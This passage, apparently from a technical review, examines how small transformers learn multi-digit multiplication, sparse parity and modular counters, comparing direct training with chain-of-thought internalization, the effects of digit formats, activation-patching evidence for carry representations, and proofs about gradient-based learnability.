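Larger MathGLM models do better, but size can't explain all the differences in the table. The smallest MathGLM is about the size of GPT-2 Small, yet it scores 80% and GPT-2 Small scores 29%. The successful networks also don't need more four-digit examples. Shen and colleagues sampled the length of each number uniformly, so only about one problem in 25, or 12,000 in total, had two four-digit numbers. That is less than a sixth of what Bai and colleagues used, but the network's accuracy on these problems still rounded to 100%. When trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, the same method gave essentially perfect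 accuracy up to 12 digits and 84% on products of two 15-digit numbers.

Zero padding probably works because it turns short problems into practice for long ones. In 00031 × 00005, the network computes 1 × 5 and 3 × 5 in the same columns where longer problems need those products, but has no other partial products to add. Longer numbers add more partial products to each column. The network gets no intermediate results, but the mix of problems lets it learn the parts separately, as written steps also do. Mixed lengths are not enough without a suitable format, as the 8% result in the plain format shows.

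Bai and colleagues showed that direct training fails under one common recipe, which uses random problems of a single length and a loss on the answer only. The experiments do not support the broader claim in the University of Chicago's account of the work, which described the directly trained model as trapped "no matter how long it trains, or how large it scales", because its architecture can't store and retrieve intermediate information. The same architecture stores that information when it trains with written steps or with the extra loss, and larger networks can learn it from answers alone if the training problems are well chosen. None of these examples of direct training shows a two-layer network mastering four-digit multiplication, so a network that small may still need supervision of its intermediate results.

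### Multiplication on a grid

Wei disputes the diagnosis of long-range dependency. He calls such a dependency a mirage if another combination of data layout and network removes it and also gives a simpler rule that works far beyond the training examples. He argues that multiplication meets both conditions on his grid of partial products.

His network is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at the same time by the same rule, each using only its own value and those of its immediate neighbours. At each step, every value outside column 0 moves one row down and one column towards column 0. The product of bits i and j starts in cell (i, j), so it reaches column 0 at row i + j, the row for its place value. Each cell in column 0 also handles carries by keeping the remainder after division by 2 and passing the rest to the cell below.

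For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, column 0 goes through the following values.

| Step | 1s | 2s | 4s | 8s | 16s | 32s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After two steps, all the partial products have arrived. The carry from the 4s then moves one row per step until the column contains 1 + 2 + 32 = 35.

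The 321-parameter network learned this rule from examples of single steps. Each example started with two numbers of 2 to 6 bits. The correct rule ran on them for a random number of steps, and the network learned to predict the next state of the grid. At test time the network applies its rule repeatedly, rounding every cell to a whole number after each step so that small errors can't build up. It scored perfectly on numbers of up to 4,096 bits, about 683 times the longest in training. It was tested on only 50 pairs at each of the longer lengths, but all ten training runs with different random seeds succeeded.

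The automaton avoids long-range connections by taking many short steps. It multiplies two 4,096-bit numbers in 4,106 steps, and the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the numbers. Wei does not count information that travels from cell to cell as long-range dependency, and compares it to sunlight, which takes eight minutes to reach the Earth and so does not act at a distance. A two-layer transformer can't repeat a local rule even eight times before it writes a digit, let alone thousands of times. Written steps would give it more rounds of computation, but direct training doesn't include them. The automaton therefore shows that multiplication can do without long-range connections if there is enough time, but not how a transformer of fixed depth could do without them.

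Wei's comparison supports this reply. He trained three small transformers on the same grid, and all of them learned to predict a single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on numbers longer than those in training. The better layout also needed a network that could repeat the step reliably. The automaton was trained on the correct next state at every step, which is closer supervision than the column totals that Bai and colleagues supplied. Its success doesn't show that the layout alone causes direct training to fail, because Wei changed the layout, the network and the supervision together.

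A weaker version of his objection has better support, because the way a problem is written also affects how well a fixed-depth transformer learns it. Zero padding had a large effect in Shen and colleagues' experiments, and Satariyan and colleagues raised a directly trained transformer's accuracy on four-digit products from 1% to 89% by putting spaces between the digits.

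## A carry stored as an angle in a model trained without written steps

Satariyan and colleagues trained their multiplication network only on questions and answers, so it had no written steps to internalize. Their study is relevant here because, unlike Bai and colleagues, they used activation patching to test what the network relies on. They were looking for the carry, which the network needs in nearly every column but never writes out.

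The network learns much faster with written steps, reaching 100% accuracy within 13,000 training updates. Satariyan and colleagues set that version aside because it writes out its calculation, which leaves little to find inside the network.

### Spaces between the digits

The network has six layers with four attention heads each and 4.8 million parameters, not counting the embeddings. It trained on a million products of numbers from 0 to 9999, about 1% of all possible pairs. Zeros pad every number to a fixed length, and the most significant digit comes first. In the spaced format, a space token separates each digit from the next, so 331 × 15 = 4,965 becomes

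0 3 3 1 * 0 0 1 5 = 0 0 0 0 4 9 6 5

The compact format leaves out the spaces. Three spaced runs with different random seeds reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy. A single compact run reached 1%, and its middle digits had not converged after 200,000 updates, twice as many as in the spaced runs.

Satariyan and colleagues balanced the training problems by the number of columns that receive a carry, from none to seven, rather than using a random sample. Problems with many carries seem to be common among random pairs, although the researchers explain the balancing by saying that such problems are rare. The units column alone produces a carry in 58% of random pairs, and the middle columns nearly always produce one. Balancing the counts therefore mostly adds problems with few carries, such as 1021 × 1022, which has none.

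Including easy problems in the training data can greatly improve accuracy. Shen and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to ten digits, padded with zeros and with the digits of the answer reversed. Accuracy on four-digit products was 0% when the training data had no one-digit factors and 100% when about 2% of the factors had one digit. The balanced data may therefore have helped Satariyan and colleagues' network too, although a million problems were not enough by themselves in the compact run.

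In the spaced format, the network learns the answer digits from the outside in, starting with c_0 and c_7, then c_1 and c_6, then c_2 and c_5, and finally c_3 and c_4. Satariyan and colleagues call this carry-chain order, but the name doesn't quite fit, because c_7 is at the far end of the chain and is among the first digits learned.

### Carries with the most significant digit first

The network prints the product from left to right, which makes the carries harder to compute. In 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, it has printed 4, 1 and 7 when it reaches the ten-thousands digit. The ten-thousands column has a sum of 23 and a carry-in of 4, so its total is 27 and the next digit is 7. The digits already printed don't help much. The hundred-thousands digit shows that the ten-thousands column must carry 2, so that column's total lies between 20 and 29, but this leaves all ten possibilities for the next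 digit.

The network must therefore compute the carry-in from the question. The four lower columns add up to 49,965, and dividing by 10,000 gives 4.9965, which rounds down to a carry of 4. A network that prints the units first has already produced the digits 9965 and can subtract them, as in the weighted sum for Bai and colleagues' network.

Qiu and colleagues saw this difference in their one-layer networks, which multiply a long number by a single digit. With three attention heads, accuracy was 99.3% when the network printed the units digit first and 89.8% when it printed it last. In the units-first network, one head attended mainly to the answer digits already printed, and the researchers concluded that it handled chains of carries. The other network had no such head and did poorly on long chains.

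### A ring of carries at the prediction slot

A language model predicts each token from the hidden state at the position before it. In the spaced format, the position before a digit holds a space, which Satariyan and colleagues call the prediction slot of that digit. In the compact format, it holds the previous digit of the answer, so the same hidden state must represent that digit and predict the next one.

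The space token contains no information about the numbers when it enters the network. In a plot of the input embeddings, the ten digits lie on a circle and the space lies near its centre. Deeper in the network, the hidden states at the prediction slots also form rings.

Satariyan and colleagues number the six layers as blocks 0 to 5. They collected the hidden states at the slot for c_3 from many problems and plotted them with a diffusion map, a method that places similar states close together. After block 3, the states lie around a ring in order of their carry-in, so a state's angle indicates its carry. After block 5, this order is gone and the states are grouped by the digit the network is about to output.

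They compare the ring to a dial. When no column receives a carry, as in 1021 × 1022, the states at each slot cover only a short arc. In problems such as 5176 × 9739, where all seven columns receive carries, the states cover most of the ring because the carries take many different values.

However, the range of carries may not fully explain the shape. Columns 3 to 7 have the clearest rings, and columns 0 to 2 have only arcs or partial rings. Yet the carry into column 7 ranges only from 0 to 9, while the carry into column 2 can be as large as 17. Column 7 has no partial products, so its carry-in is also its answer digit. Its ring could therefore encode that digit.

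### Transplanting a carry

A plot can only show that the hidden states vary with the carry. To test whether the network uses these states, Satariyan and colleagues applied activation patching. They took pairs of problems with different carries into the same column and copied one hidden state at a time from the source problem into the target problem.

They also matched each target with a source that had the same column sum, or the closest one available. The match was exact in 90–96% of cases. The following made-up example for column 3 shows why this matching matters.

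| Problem | Column sum | Carry-in | Column total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 48 | 10 | 58 | 8 |
| Matched source | 48 | 5 | 53 | 3 |
| Unmatched source | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 |

If the patch transfers only the carry, the target's digit should change from 8 to 3 with either source. But the inserted state may also contain the source's column sum. With the unmatched source, the digit would then become 6, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the carry had not been transferred. In a test on column 4, inserting the average state of unmatched sources gave the predicted digit in about 10% of cases, the rate expected from guessing. With matched sources, the rate was 85–95%.

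For column 3, Satariyan and colleagues replaced a carry of 10 with a carry of 5. After blocks 0 and 1, patching any single position produced the predicted digit in at most 11% of cases. From block 2 onwards, patching had almost no effect except at the column's own prediction slot, where it produced the predicted digit in 46% of cases after block 2, 67% after block 3 and 84% after block 4.

The result after block 4 is the most informative. One layer remains, and its attention heads can still read the rest of the text, including positions that reflect the original carry, yet in most cases the network answers as if the carry were 5. A patch after block 5 would prove nothing, because the network computes the digit directly from that state, so the patch would copy the source's answer.

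A second experiment varied the difference between the source's carry and the target's. If the target's carry is larger by Δ, the patch should lower the digit by Δ, wrapping round from 0 to 9. For column 3, this happened in 95–100% of cases for every difference tested, averaged over two networks. The patch also worked well for columns 1, 2 and 7 but only partly for columns 4 to 6. A difference of 10 is uninformative because the digit should stay the same. Satariyan and colleagues do not explain why the rates for column 3 are higher than the 84% in the first experiment, which tested one pair of carries.

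As they acknowledge, because the two column sums are equal, patching can't distinguish a state that contains the column total from one that contains only the carry. In the example, the digit becomes 3 whether the patch transfers the carry, 5, or the total, 53. The ring after block 3 is evidence for the carry, because its states are ordered by carry-in. Patching from sources whose column sums end in a different digit would distinguish the two possibilities. With the unmatched source above, the digit should be 3 if the slot holds the carry and 6 if it holds the total.

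Each patch replaces all 256 numbers in the hidden state, and the ring is only part of that state, so the patches don't test the ring itself either. For addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted just the fitted helix and measured how much of the effect remained. A similar test here would move a state along the ring by the angle of one carry and check whether the digit rises by one.

### The detour for column 4

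The carry takes a less direct route in column 4. Patching the column's own slot has no effect through block 3, but patching the slot for column 5 after block 2 or 3 changes column 4's digit as predicted in 36–39% of cases. After block 4, patching column 4's own slot produces the predicted change in 15% of cases.

This detour makes sense given the order of the digits. The network prints c_5 before c_4, and c_5 depends on the carry out of column 4, which depends in turn on the carry into column 4. It is therefore useful to compute the carry into column 4 at the slot for column 5. Because attention can read earlier positions, the slot for column 4 can then copy the result. Satariyan and colleagues describe this as a relay and report a similar one for column 5.

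These results don't fully account for the carry, because patching any single position before the last block transfers it in fewer than half of the cases. The network may spread the carry over several positions or keep more than one copy. Much of it also seems to reach the column's own slot only in the last block. Satariyan and colleagues did not identify the attention heads that move the carry, and patching shows where the carry is but not how the network computed it.

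The outermost columns need fewer layers. In all three networks, patching the slots for columns 1 and 7 reached its full effect by block 1, at 78% and 100%. The column 7 result is surprising if the carry has to pass through the columns one at a time, because two layers are too few for seven columns. The network may estimate the leading digit from the size of the two numbers, or combine many columns in parallel.

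### Off-by-one errors

The best network still gets about one product in nine wrong. Most errors fall on c_3 and c_4, and the printed digit is almost always off by one. For 8331 × 5015, a c_4 that is one too high would give 41,789,965 instead of 41,779,965.

Satariyan and colleagues offer two explanations for digits that are off by one. The network's carry may be off by one, which makes the digit off by one too. Or the network may have the right carry but place the answer slightly wrong on its circle of digits, where neighbouring digits differ by one.

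The arithmetic of the carry makes the first explanation plausible. In the example, the network must round 4.9965 down to 4, so an estimate that is too high by 0.004 would produce a carry of 5 and the wrong digit. If this is the cause, errors should be most common when the lower columns come close to the next carry, a pattern there is no obvious reason to expect if the circle of digits is the cause. The published error counts are not broken down by how close the lower columns come to the next carry.

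### Why might the spaces help?

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that spaces help because each answer digit gets a position with no other use. They mention two other explanations, extra positions for computation and better column alignment, but have not tested any of the three.

Extra positions can help a model even when they contain nothing meaningful. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) describes a small transformer trained on 3SUM, the problem of finding three items in a list that add up to zero. The model did better when a row of dots came before its answer, and the advantage grew with the length of the list. The spaces, like these dots and the placeholders that some researchers put in place of written steps, add room for parallel work but don't allow a longer sequence of steps.

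If this explains the benefit, the spaces in the answer should matter more than those in the question. When the network reaches a space between the digits of the first number, it hasn't read the second number yet, so it can't do anything with it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes a similar pattern in large pre-trained models. On one addition task, 50 dots between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, but filler tokens before the question didn't help. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) also suggests that the answer matters more. In small networks trained on three-digit addition, splitting numbers into digits affected performance mainly through the output. However, that experiment changed the number of digits per token and did not add separators.

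Alignment seems less likely to be the reason. It matters when models have to work out which digits belong together. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) found that a model struggled with five-digit addition when spaces separated the digits, but learned to add numbers of up to 60 digits when markers gave each digit's place value. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that commas grouping digits from the right helped pre-trained models add, but the same number of separators grouping them from the left did not give the same benefit. In Satariyan and colleagues' experiment, zero padding already gives every digit a fixed place in both formats, so the spaces can do little to align them.

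Some networks do not need separate prediction slots. Shen and colleagues also put a space before each digit, but only so that GPT-2's tokenizer would treat each digit as one token, so the spaces did not create extra positions. Their 12-layer network still got 73% of four-digit products right with zero padding and the most significant digit first. Qiu and colleagues used the same digit order for five-digit products, without separators, and accuracy rose from 7.5% with four layers to 64.9% with eight.

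Compared with these results, 1% looks low for a six-layer network on shorter numbers. It could partly be bad luck, since there was only one compact run. Three successes against one failure still suggest that the spaces help, but measuring how much would take several compact runs.

### Comparison with the internalized network

The two networks differ in almost every respect, including the evidence about their internals.

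| | Bai and colleagues, internalized steps | Satariyan and colleagues, spaced format |
|---|---|---|
| Training | written steps, gradually removed | questions and answers only |
| Training problems | 80,800 | 1,000,000, balanced by carries |
| Layers | 2 | 6 |
| First digit printed | units | most significant |
| Accuracy | 100% | 78–89% |
| Main finding | stored pairs of digits, column totals readable by probes | carry-in on a ring at the prediction slot |
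| Activation patching | not reported | yes |

The findings are compatible. Bai and colleagues' probes recover the column total at the position that predicts the digit, and Satariyan and colleagues' patches transfer either the carry or the column total at the corresponding position. Both networks end with a code for the answer digit, which in Bai and colleagues' network is the pentagonal prism. But the internalized network may not have the ring, because a network that prints the units first can get each column total from the digits it has already printed, without representing the carry separately.

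The patching experiment would not transfer well to the internalized network either. That network has only two layers, so the prediction slot receives no information from other positions after the second layer's attention. Any later patch at that slot copies the source's answer, and an earlier one may come before the network has collected the necessary digit pairs. It would be better to patch the pairs stored in the attention tree.

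Satariyan and colleagues' results qualify Bai and colleagues' claim that training on answers alone does not teach a transformer long-range dependencies. Satariyan and colleagues' compact run supports the claim, since the middle digits stalled there too, even with three times as many layers and 12 times as much data. But their spaced network learned to compute carries from answers alone. The spaces contained no information about the carries, and no extra loss rewarded computing them. Training on answers alone can therefore be enough, at least for a six-layer network with this format and balanced data. Nobody has reported whether adding spaces would also work for Bai and colleagues' two-layer network, which has fewer layers for relaying a carry from one position to another.

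## Parity: two proofs that end in different internal solutions

Researchers have to take a trained multiplication network apart to find out what it computes, and they have recovered only part of the calculation. Parity is simple enough for a mathematical proof. Two papers from 2026 prove that a network can learn parity with written steps and still compute it after training removes them. Both proofs also specify the finished network's weights, and the two networks solve the task in different ways.

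Each question is a string of n bits, and the network has to decide whether k secret bits in it contain an odd number of ones. The secret positions stay the same throughout training and testing, but the question doesn't mark them. Counting the ones is easy, so the main difficulty is finding these positions. Suppose n = 8, the secret positions are 1, 4, 5 and 7, and the question is 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1. The secret bits are then 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is odd.

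### Why answers alone give almost no clue

A network that has found three of the four secret positions predicts the answer no more accurately than one that has found none. The fourth bit is as likely to be 1 as 0, so the parity of the other three matches the answer exactly half the time. The same is true of any wrong set of positions, so accuracy doesn't rise as the network gets closer to the right set.

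Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, trace the problem to the gradient. If a one is written as −1 and a zero as +1, the parity y is the product of the secret bits. Any two different parities are then uncorrelated over random inputs. When training minimizes squared error, the answers affect the gradient only through the average of y · g(x), where g(x) is the rate at which the network's output changes with a given weight. Let N be the number of possible choices of secret positions. Because the N parities are uncorrelated, the squares of these averages add up to at most the average of g². For a typical choice, therefore,

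|E[y · g]| ≤ √(E[g²] / N), roughly.

With k = 16 secret bits out of n = 30, N is about 145 million, so the answers contribute a signal about 1/12,000 the size of g. The random variation in a batch of B examples is about 1/√B, so detecting the signal in a single gradient would require on the order of 145 million examples. If k grows in proportion to n, N grows exponentially.

Wies and colleagues proved that if every gradient contains a tiny error, a network may still do no better than guessing after any polynomial number of training steps. Kim and Suzuki extend this result to finite training sets. Both theorems assume that an adversary chooses the errors, which is a harsher condition than ordinary noise.

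They also apply only to methods that learn from averaged gradients. As Kim and Suzuki point out, each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can find the secret positions from about n examples in about n³ operations. But it has to store those examples, and *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit based on memory. If training has less than about nk bits of memory and goes through the data a fixed number of times, a transformer needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with k. The paper also proves that a one-layer transformer within this limit has weights that compute the parity perfectly, but, as with the two-layer multiplication network, direct training doesn't find them.

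### What the written steps add

Wen and colleagues' written steps are running parities, which add one secret bit at a time. For the secret bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the steps are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last step is the answer. Each step depends only on the step before it and one new bit, so given the previous step, only one input position correlates with the next step. The gradient can distinguish that position from the others even when attention is spread evenly over the whole text.

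Wen and colleagues prove that about n examples are then enough, apart from logarithmic factors. In the trained network, nearly all the attention at each step goes to the one secret bit that step needs. They also trained four-layer transformers on 30-bit questions and counted the examples each one used to reach perfect validation accuracy. The number grew linearly with k with written steps and exponentially without them. Direct training did succeed with three secret bits, which can be chosen in only 4,060 ways.

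Kim and Suzuki instead arrange the steps as a binary tree, taking the parities of pairs of bits, then of pairs of those results, and so on. For 16 secret bits this takes 15 steps. At each step the network has to find the right pair of positions among at most 946, rather than the right set of 16 among 145 million. Their one-layer transformer learns all the steps in a single gradient update, as long as it reads the correct earlier steps during training. But to answer a question, it has to apply its layer repeatedly and write out the intermediate parities.

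### One level of the tree in each layer

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* starts from the same tree and gives each level its own layer, so a single pass can replace the written steps. In the eight-bit example, the steps occupy positions 9 to 11, after the question. Position 9 combines the first two secret bits, position 10 combines the other two, and position 11 combines their results.

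As in multiplication, a weighted average is not yet a product. Here a fixed function φ, which Kim and Suzuki also used, takes the place of the MLP and makes the conversion. It satisfies φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1, so that for any a and b equal to 1 or −1,

φ((a + b)/2) = ab.

The experiments use φ(t) = −cos(πt). With ones written as −1, the secret bits in the example are −1, +1, −1 and −1.

| Position | Layer that computes it | Positions it reads | Average | φ(average) | Meaning |
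|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 and 4 | (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 | −1 | odd |
| 10 | 1 | 5 and 7 | (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 | +1 | even |
| 11 | 2 | 9 and 10 | (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 | −1 | odd |

Training for this example takes two stages. In the first, the text contains the correct values at all three positions, and layer 1 learns to compute the values at positions 9 and 10. In the second, zeros replace those two values in the text, so layer 1 has to supply them, and layer 2 learns to combine them. Each stage removes a whole level, so k secret bits need log₂ k stages. For 16 bits, that is four stages, compared with 15 if training removed the steps one token at a time.

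The zeros serve as storage, like the placeholders in other deletion schedules. Layer 1 can write the two pair parities there at the same time, and layer 2 can read them. The paper cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that such padding lets transformers compute more. With 30 input bits, 16 of them secret, the network processes 45 positions instead of 30, but it still answers in one pass.

The theorem covers networks with L = log₂ k layers and values of k that grow in proportion to n. Each stage takes one gradient step on a fresh batch of B = Ω(n^{2+ε}) examples, where ε is any positive constant and Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". For large enough n, the finished network's output f on the test questions then satisfies

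|f − y| ≤ exp(−Ω(n^{ε/16}))

with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(n^{ε/2})). In other words, a polynomial number of examples gives nearly perfect answers without written steps, whereas the hardness results rule this out for direct training with the same kind of gradients.

### Why a new stage leaves the earlier layers alone

At the start of a stage, the new layer's attention scores are all zero, so it computes the average, z, of every position it is allowed to read. This average is usually close to 0, where φ(z) ≈ −1 + cz² for some constant c. Squaring z produces a product for every pair of positions, and only one of these products always equals the target. The others are uncorrelated with the target, and the batch is large enough to keep chance correlations small.

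The gradient therefore raises the scores of the two correct positions, which are that node's children in the tree. In the first stage, the signal for each child is 2c/n², and everything else is of a smaller order. The learning rate is large enough to turn this signal into a whole number K in one step. Training then rounds every score to the nearest integer, so the children score K and all other positions score 0. If K is large, each child gets almost exactly half of the attention.

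The next layer has the same task one level up, with the parities from the layer below as its inputs. Training it does not disturb the lower layer, because φ is flat at −1, 0 and 1, the only averages two correct children can produce. A small change to the lower layer's attention therefore hardly affects that layer's output, so the gradient for that attention is almost zero, and rounding removes what is left.

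The flat points also shrink errors passed up the tree. If an average is 0.01 instead of 0, the output is −0.9995 instead of −1.

The theorem describes very large n, and its single-step recipe would not work well on short questions. The recipe sets K to n^{ε/16}, rounded up, which gives K = 2 for n = 30 and ε = 1. The two children would then together receive only about a third of the attention.

The experiment used 30 input bits and 16 secret bits, and trained a four-layer network with AdamW for 500 steps per stage. The validation loss jumped each time training removed another level, then quickly returned to nearly zero. The final network answered every validation question correctly, and its attention was concentrated on the two children of each node.

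### A running parity that becomes a sum

Tsilivis and colleagues prove their result for a network with only one layer. Its written steps are running parities, and training deletes them from the left, one at a time. Bits here are 0 and 1. The attention has no softmax, the usual operation that makes attention weights positive and forces them to add up to 1, so its weights can be any numbers. If a_j is the value at position j, the output at position i is

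f_i = σ(Σ_{j≤i} W_ij a_j).

The function σ is fixed. It equals 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones, with straight lines in between.

In the first phase, the network learns to write all the steps. To extend the running parity, it puts a weight of −1 on the previous step and −1 on the next secret bit. If the running parity is 1 and the next bit is 1, the sum is −2, which is even, so the new parity is 0. (The minus signs come from a convention for slopes at the corners of the zigzag and make no difference to the answer.)

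Each later phase deletes the earliest remaining step. The network then has to output the next running parity right after the question, which it does by adding one more secret bit to its sum. The table shows the output at that position after each phase for the secret bits 1, 0, 1, 1.

| After phase | Secret bits in the sum | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | −1 | 1 |
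| 3 | 1, 0, 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | −3 | 1 |

By the end of training, the network adds all the secret bits at once and checks whether the total is odd. It no longer computes the running parities 1, 1 and 0.

The proof works because each phase changes the target by a single bit. Suppose the sum from the previous phase is m on some question, and the new secret bit is p. The correct output is σ(m − p). If the updated weights change the sum to m − v, with v no more than 1 away from p, the loss is

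½(σ(m − v) − σ(m − p))² = ½(v − p)².

The zigzag has a slope of 1 or −1 on either side of the target, so training behaves like ordinary linear regression in which the network has to predict one input bit from all of them. The solution puts all the weight on that bit. If training deleted two steps at once, the missing change would be the parity of two new bits. That parity is uncorrelated with either bit, so the regression would not single them out.

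According to the theorem, each phase needs no more than a number of gradient steps proportional to n, with a batch of n³ examples up to a logarithmic factor. After rounding, the weights are exactly right with high probability. The network then answers every possible question correctly and so meets Tsilivis and colleagues' strict definition of internalization, which their trained counter networks did not meet.

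### Telling the two networks apart

Both networks answer every ordinary question correctly and change their answer whenever a secret bit flips, so input perturbation can't distinguish them, but activation patching could. In the tree network, position 9 holds the parity of the first two secret bits. Replacing its hidden state after layer 1 with one from a question where those two bits are equal should change the answer from odd to even. The one-layer network has no such state to replace. Its sum contains the total number of ones, 3, which the tree network never computes.

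The tree network fits a combination of the vertical and parallel hypotheses. The one-layer network fits only the parallel hypothesis, and its procedure differs from the one it learned to write out.

The architectures largely determine which solution emerges. A tree needs more than one layer, so a single-layer model can't build one. The tree network can't compute parity from one sum over all the bits because its φ only works for two bits at a time. For example, the average of −1, +1, −1 and −1 is −0.5, and φ(−0.5) = 0, which is neither odd nor even. With cos(2πt) in place of φ, a layer could compute the parity of four bits in one step.

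### How much of the solution is built in

In both proofs, training adjusts only the attention scores, which depend on positions, not on the bits. The researchers fixed most of the rest of the model before training.

| Part of the network | Tree network | One-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear function | turns the average of two bits into their product | reads odd or even from a whole number |
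| Attention mask | each step can read only lower levels of the tree | ordinary, any position up to the current one |
| Gates | assign each level to one layer | none |
| Rounding | after each gradient step | at the end of each phase |

The gates are particularly helpful to the tree network. An untrained layer averages many random bits to a value near 0, which φ turns into roughly −1 for every question. If every layer could write at every position, this nearly constant output would overwhelm the weak signal that identifies the children. The gates let each layer write only at the positions for its own level. In ordinary training, the network would have to learn this restriction.

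In the first stage, the gates pass the correct values for the higher levels from the training text straight to the output, so the network learns only to combine pairs of input bits. At that point it could not write out the whole tree by itself. It never carries out the slow procedure it is supposed to internalize, and the written steps mainly supply a correct target for each layer in turn.

The steps have a similar role in the one-layer network. It learns to write them, but with separate weights from those that produce the final answer. The output directly after the question can depend only on the question, because the remaining steps come later in the text. Training would therefore find the same final weights without any written steps if the targets were the parity of one secret bit, then two, then three. The proof shows that gradually harder targets can lead to a solution that direct training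 misses, but it doesn't show that a network reuses its skill at writing steps.

Some of the built-in parts seem to matter less than the fixed function σ. Tsilivis and colleagues trained their one-layer network without rounding on 20-bit questions with nine secret bits, and it still found the right positions. They suspect that σ explains why the theorem guarantees correct answers on all inputs, while ordinary transformers, which have to learn their nonlinear operations, often fail on unfamiliar ones.

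Another experiment trained all the weights of an ordinary two-layer network with no attention. The questions had 25 bits, 12 of them secret, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. With noisy labels, plain Gaussian elimination no longer works, and nobody knows an efficient method that learns parity from the answers alone. The network first received the running parities as extra inputs, which training then replaced with zeros one by one. It learned to answer without them, while direct training failed. This suggests that gradual removal can work without a built-in parity function, though the accuracies don't show whether the network computes parity with a sum, a tree or something else.

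It is less clear how to use level-by-level deletion on other tasks. The levels of the parity tree determine which steps to remove together, but the written solution to a word problem has no marked levels, and *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* acknowledges that language models would need some rule for dividing the solution up.

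## Counters: steps absorbed into width, and errors on unfamiliar inputs

Parity is the simplest counter, with a total that wraps round at 2. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers on larger counters, but without a proof that the training would succeed. These transformers were ordinary GPT-2-style networks whose MLPs had to learn the arithmetic, whereas the one-layer network in their parity proof had a parity function built in. Unlike the parity task, the counter questions have no secret positions, because every number in the list affects the total. The only difficulty is combining 15 to 25 inputs in one pass.

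### The task

A counter modulo n has a state q between 0 and n − 1. At each step it adds an input σ from the same range and keeps the remainder after division by n:

q_t = (q_{t−1} + σ_t) mod n

For example, a counter modulo 7 that starts at 0 and receives 3, 5, 6 and 2 passes through the states 3, 1, 0 and 2. Given the starting state and the four inputs, a network that writes out its steps produces 3 1 0 2. Training then deletes states from the left, leaving 1 0 2, then 0 2, then only 2. The network can find the final state without the others, since 3 + 5 + 6 + 2 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

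Addition gives the same total in any order, so the experiments also included a machine whose final state depends on the order of its inputs. Its state is an arrangement of three objects, and each input leaves them in place, swaps two of them or shifts them all one place to the left. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then shifting gives ACB, while shifting first and then swapping gives CBA. All the rearrangements of three objects together form the permutation group S₃.

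The networks in the main experiments had four layers, 128 attention heads per layer, hidden states of 512 numbers and MLPs of width 2,048. Each counter network trained for 50,000 updates on batches of 128 new questions, or 6.4 million questions. There are about 10²¹ possible questions for 25 steps modulo 7, so memorization could not help. Tsilivis and colleagues trained 30 networks per setting and counted a run as successful if the network answered more than 95% of test questions correctly.

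### Which kinds of training work

Direct training failed on these machines, but training with written steps succeeded. Stepwise internalization often succeeded, including on S₃, though its success rate varied with the machine and the number of steps.

A lack of training on direct answers can't explain the difference, because the directly trained network received bare questions and answers for all 50,000 updates. For 25 steps, the deletion schedule has 25 stages of 2,000 updates each, and only the last stage uses that format.

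Direct training gives the network only the final state to learn from. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, had much more success with single-pass networks that they trained on every state. Their networks read 100 inputs and had to give the current state at each position, without reading any earlier states. For all 19 machines they tried, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. Training on every state resembles the extra loss that Bai and colleagues used for column totals, because it corrects intermediate results that the network never reads. It also supplies easy problems, since the state at the third position depends on only three inputs. Liu and colleagues' transformers could fail to find a good solution when training revealed only a few of the states.

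Changing the training questions can help too. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) tests transformers on adding 16 numbers modulo 257. Only 1.3% of a standard transformer's answers were off by at most one (the paper's threshold is 0.5% of the modulus). A different mix of questions and a modified loss raised this to 99.8% with the same number of training examples. So, as with multiplication, whether direct training fails depends on the training setup.

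### Width against depth

Four layers were enough to replace 25 written steps, and some networks succeeded with a single layer, which can't work through the states in order. Replacing each step with its own layer would have taken about 25 layers.

The one-layer networks learned best with another schedule, in which the second stage keeps every second state, the third keeps every third, and so on. For the states 3, 1, 0, 2, the text is 3 1 0 2 in the first stage, 1 2 in the second, 0 in the third, and 2 in the fourth. Some stages leave out the final state, as the third does here. A one-layer network could also need to be very wide. For the counter modulo 3, it had hidden states of 2,048 numbers and MLPs of width 8,192, both four times as wide as in the four-layer network.

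Tsilivis and colleagues then compared width and depth at a nearly fixed number of parameters, using 25 steps of the counter modulo 7. A deeper network had to be narrower to stay within the same total. The table gives their nine designs. (The published list swaps the labels of the two smaller sizes, judging by the number of weights in each design.)

| Parameters | Layers | Hidden state size | MLP width | Heads per layer |
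|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 4 | 376 | 1,024 | 94 |
| 5 million | 10 | 332 | 128 | 83 |
| 5 million | 25 | 216 | 64 | 54 |
| 12 million | 4 | 512 | 2,048 | 128 |
| 12 million | 10 | 448 | 512 | 112 |
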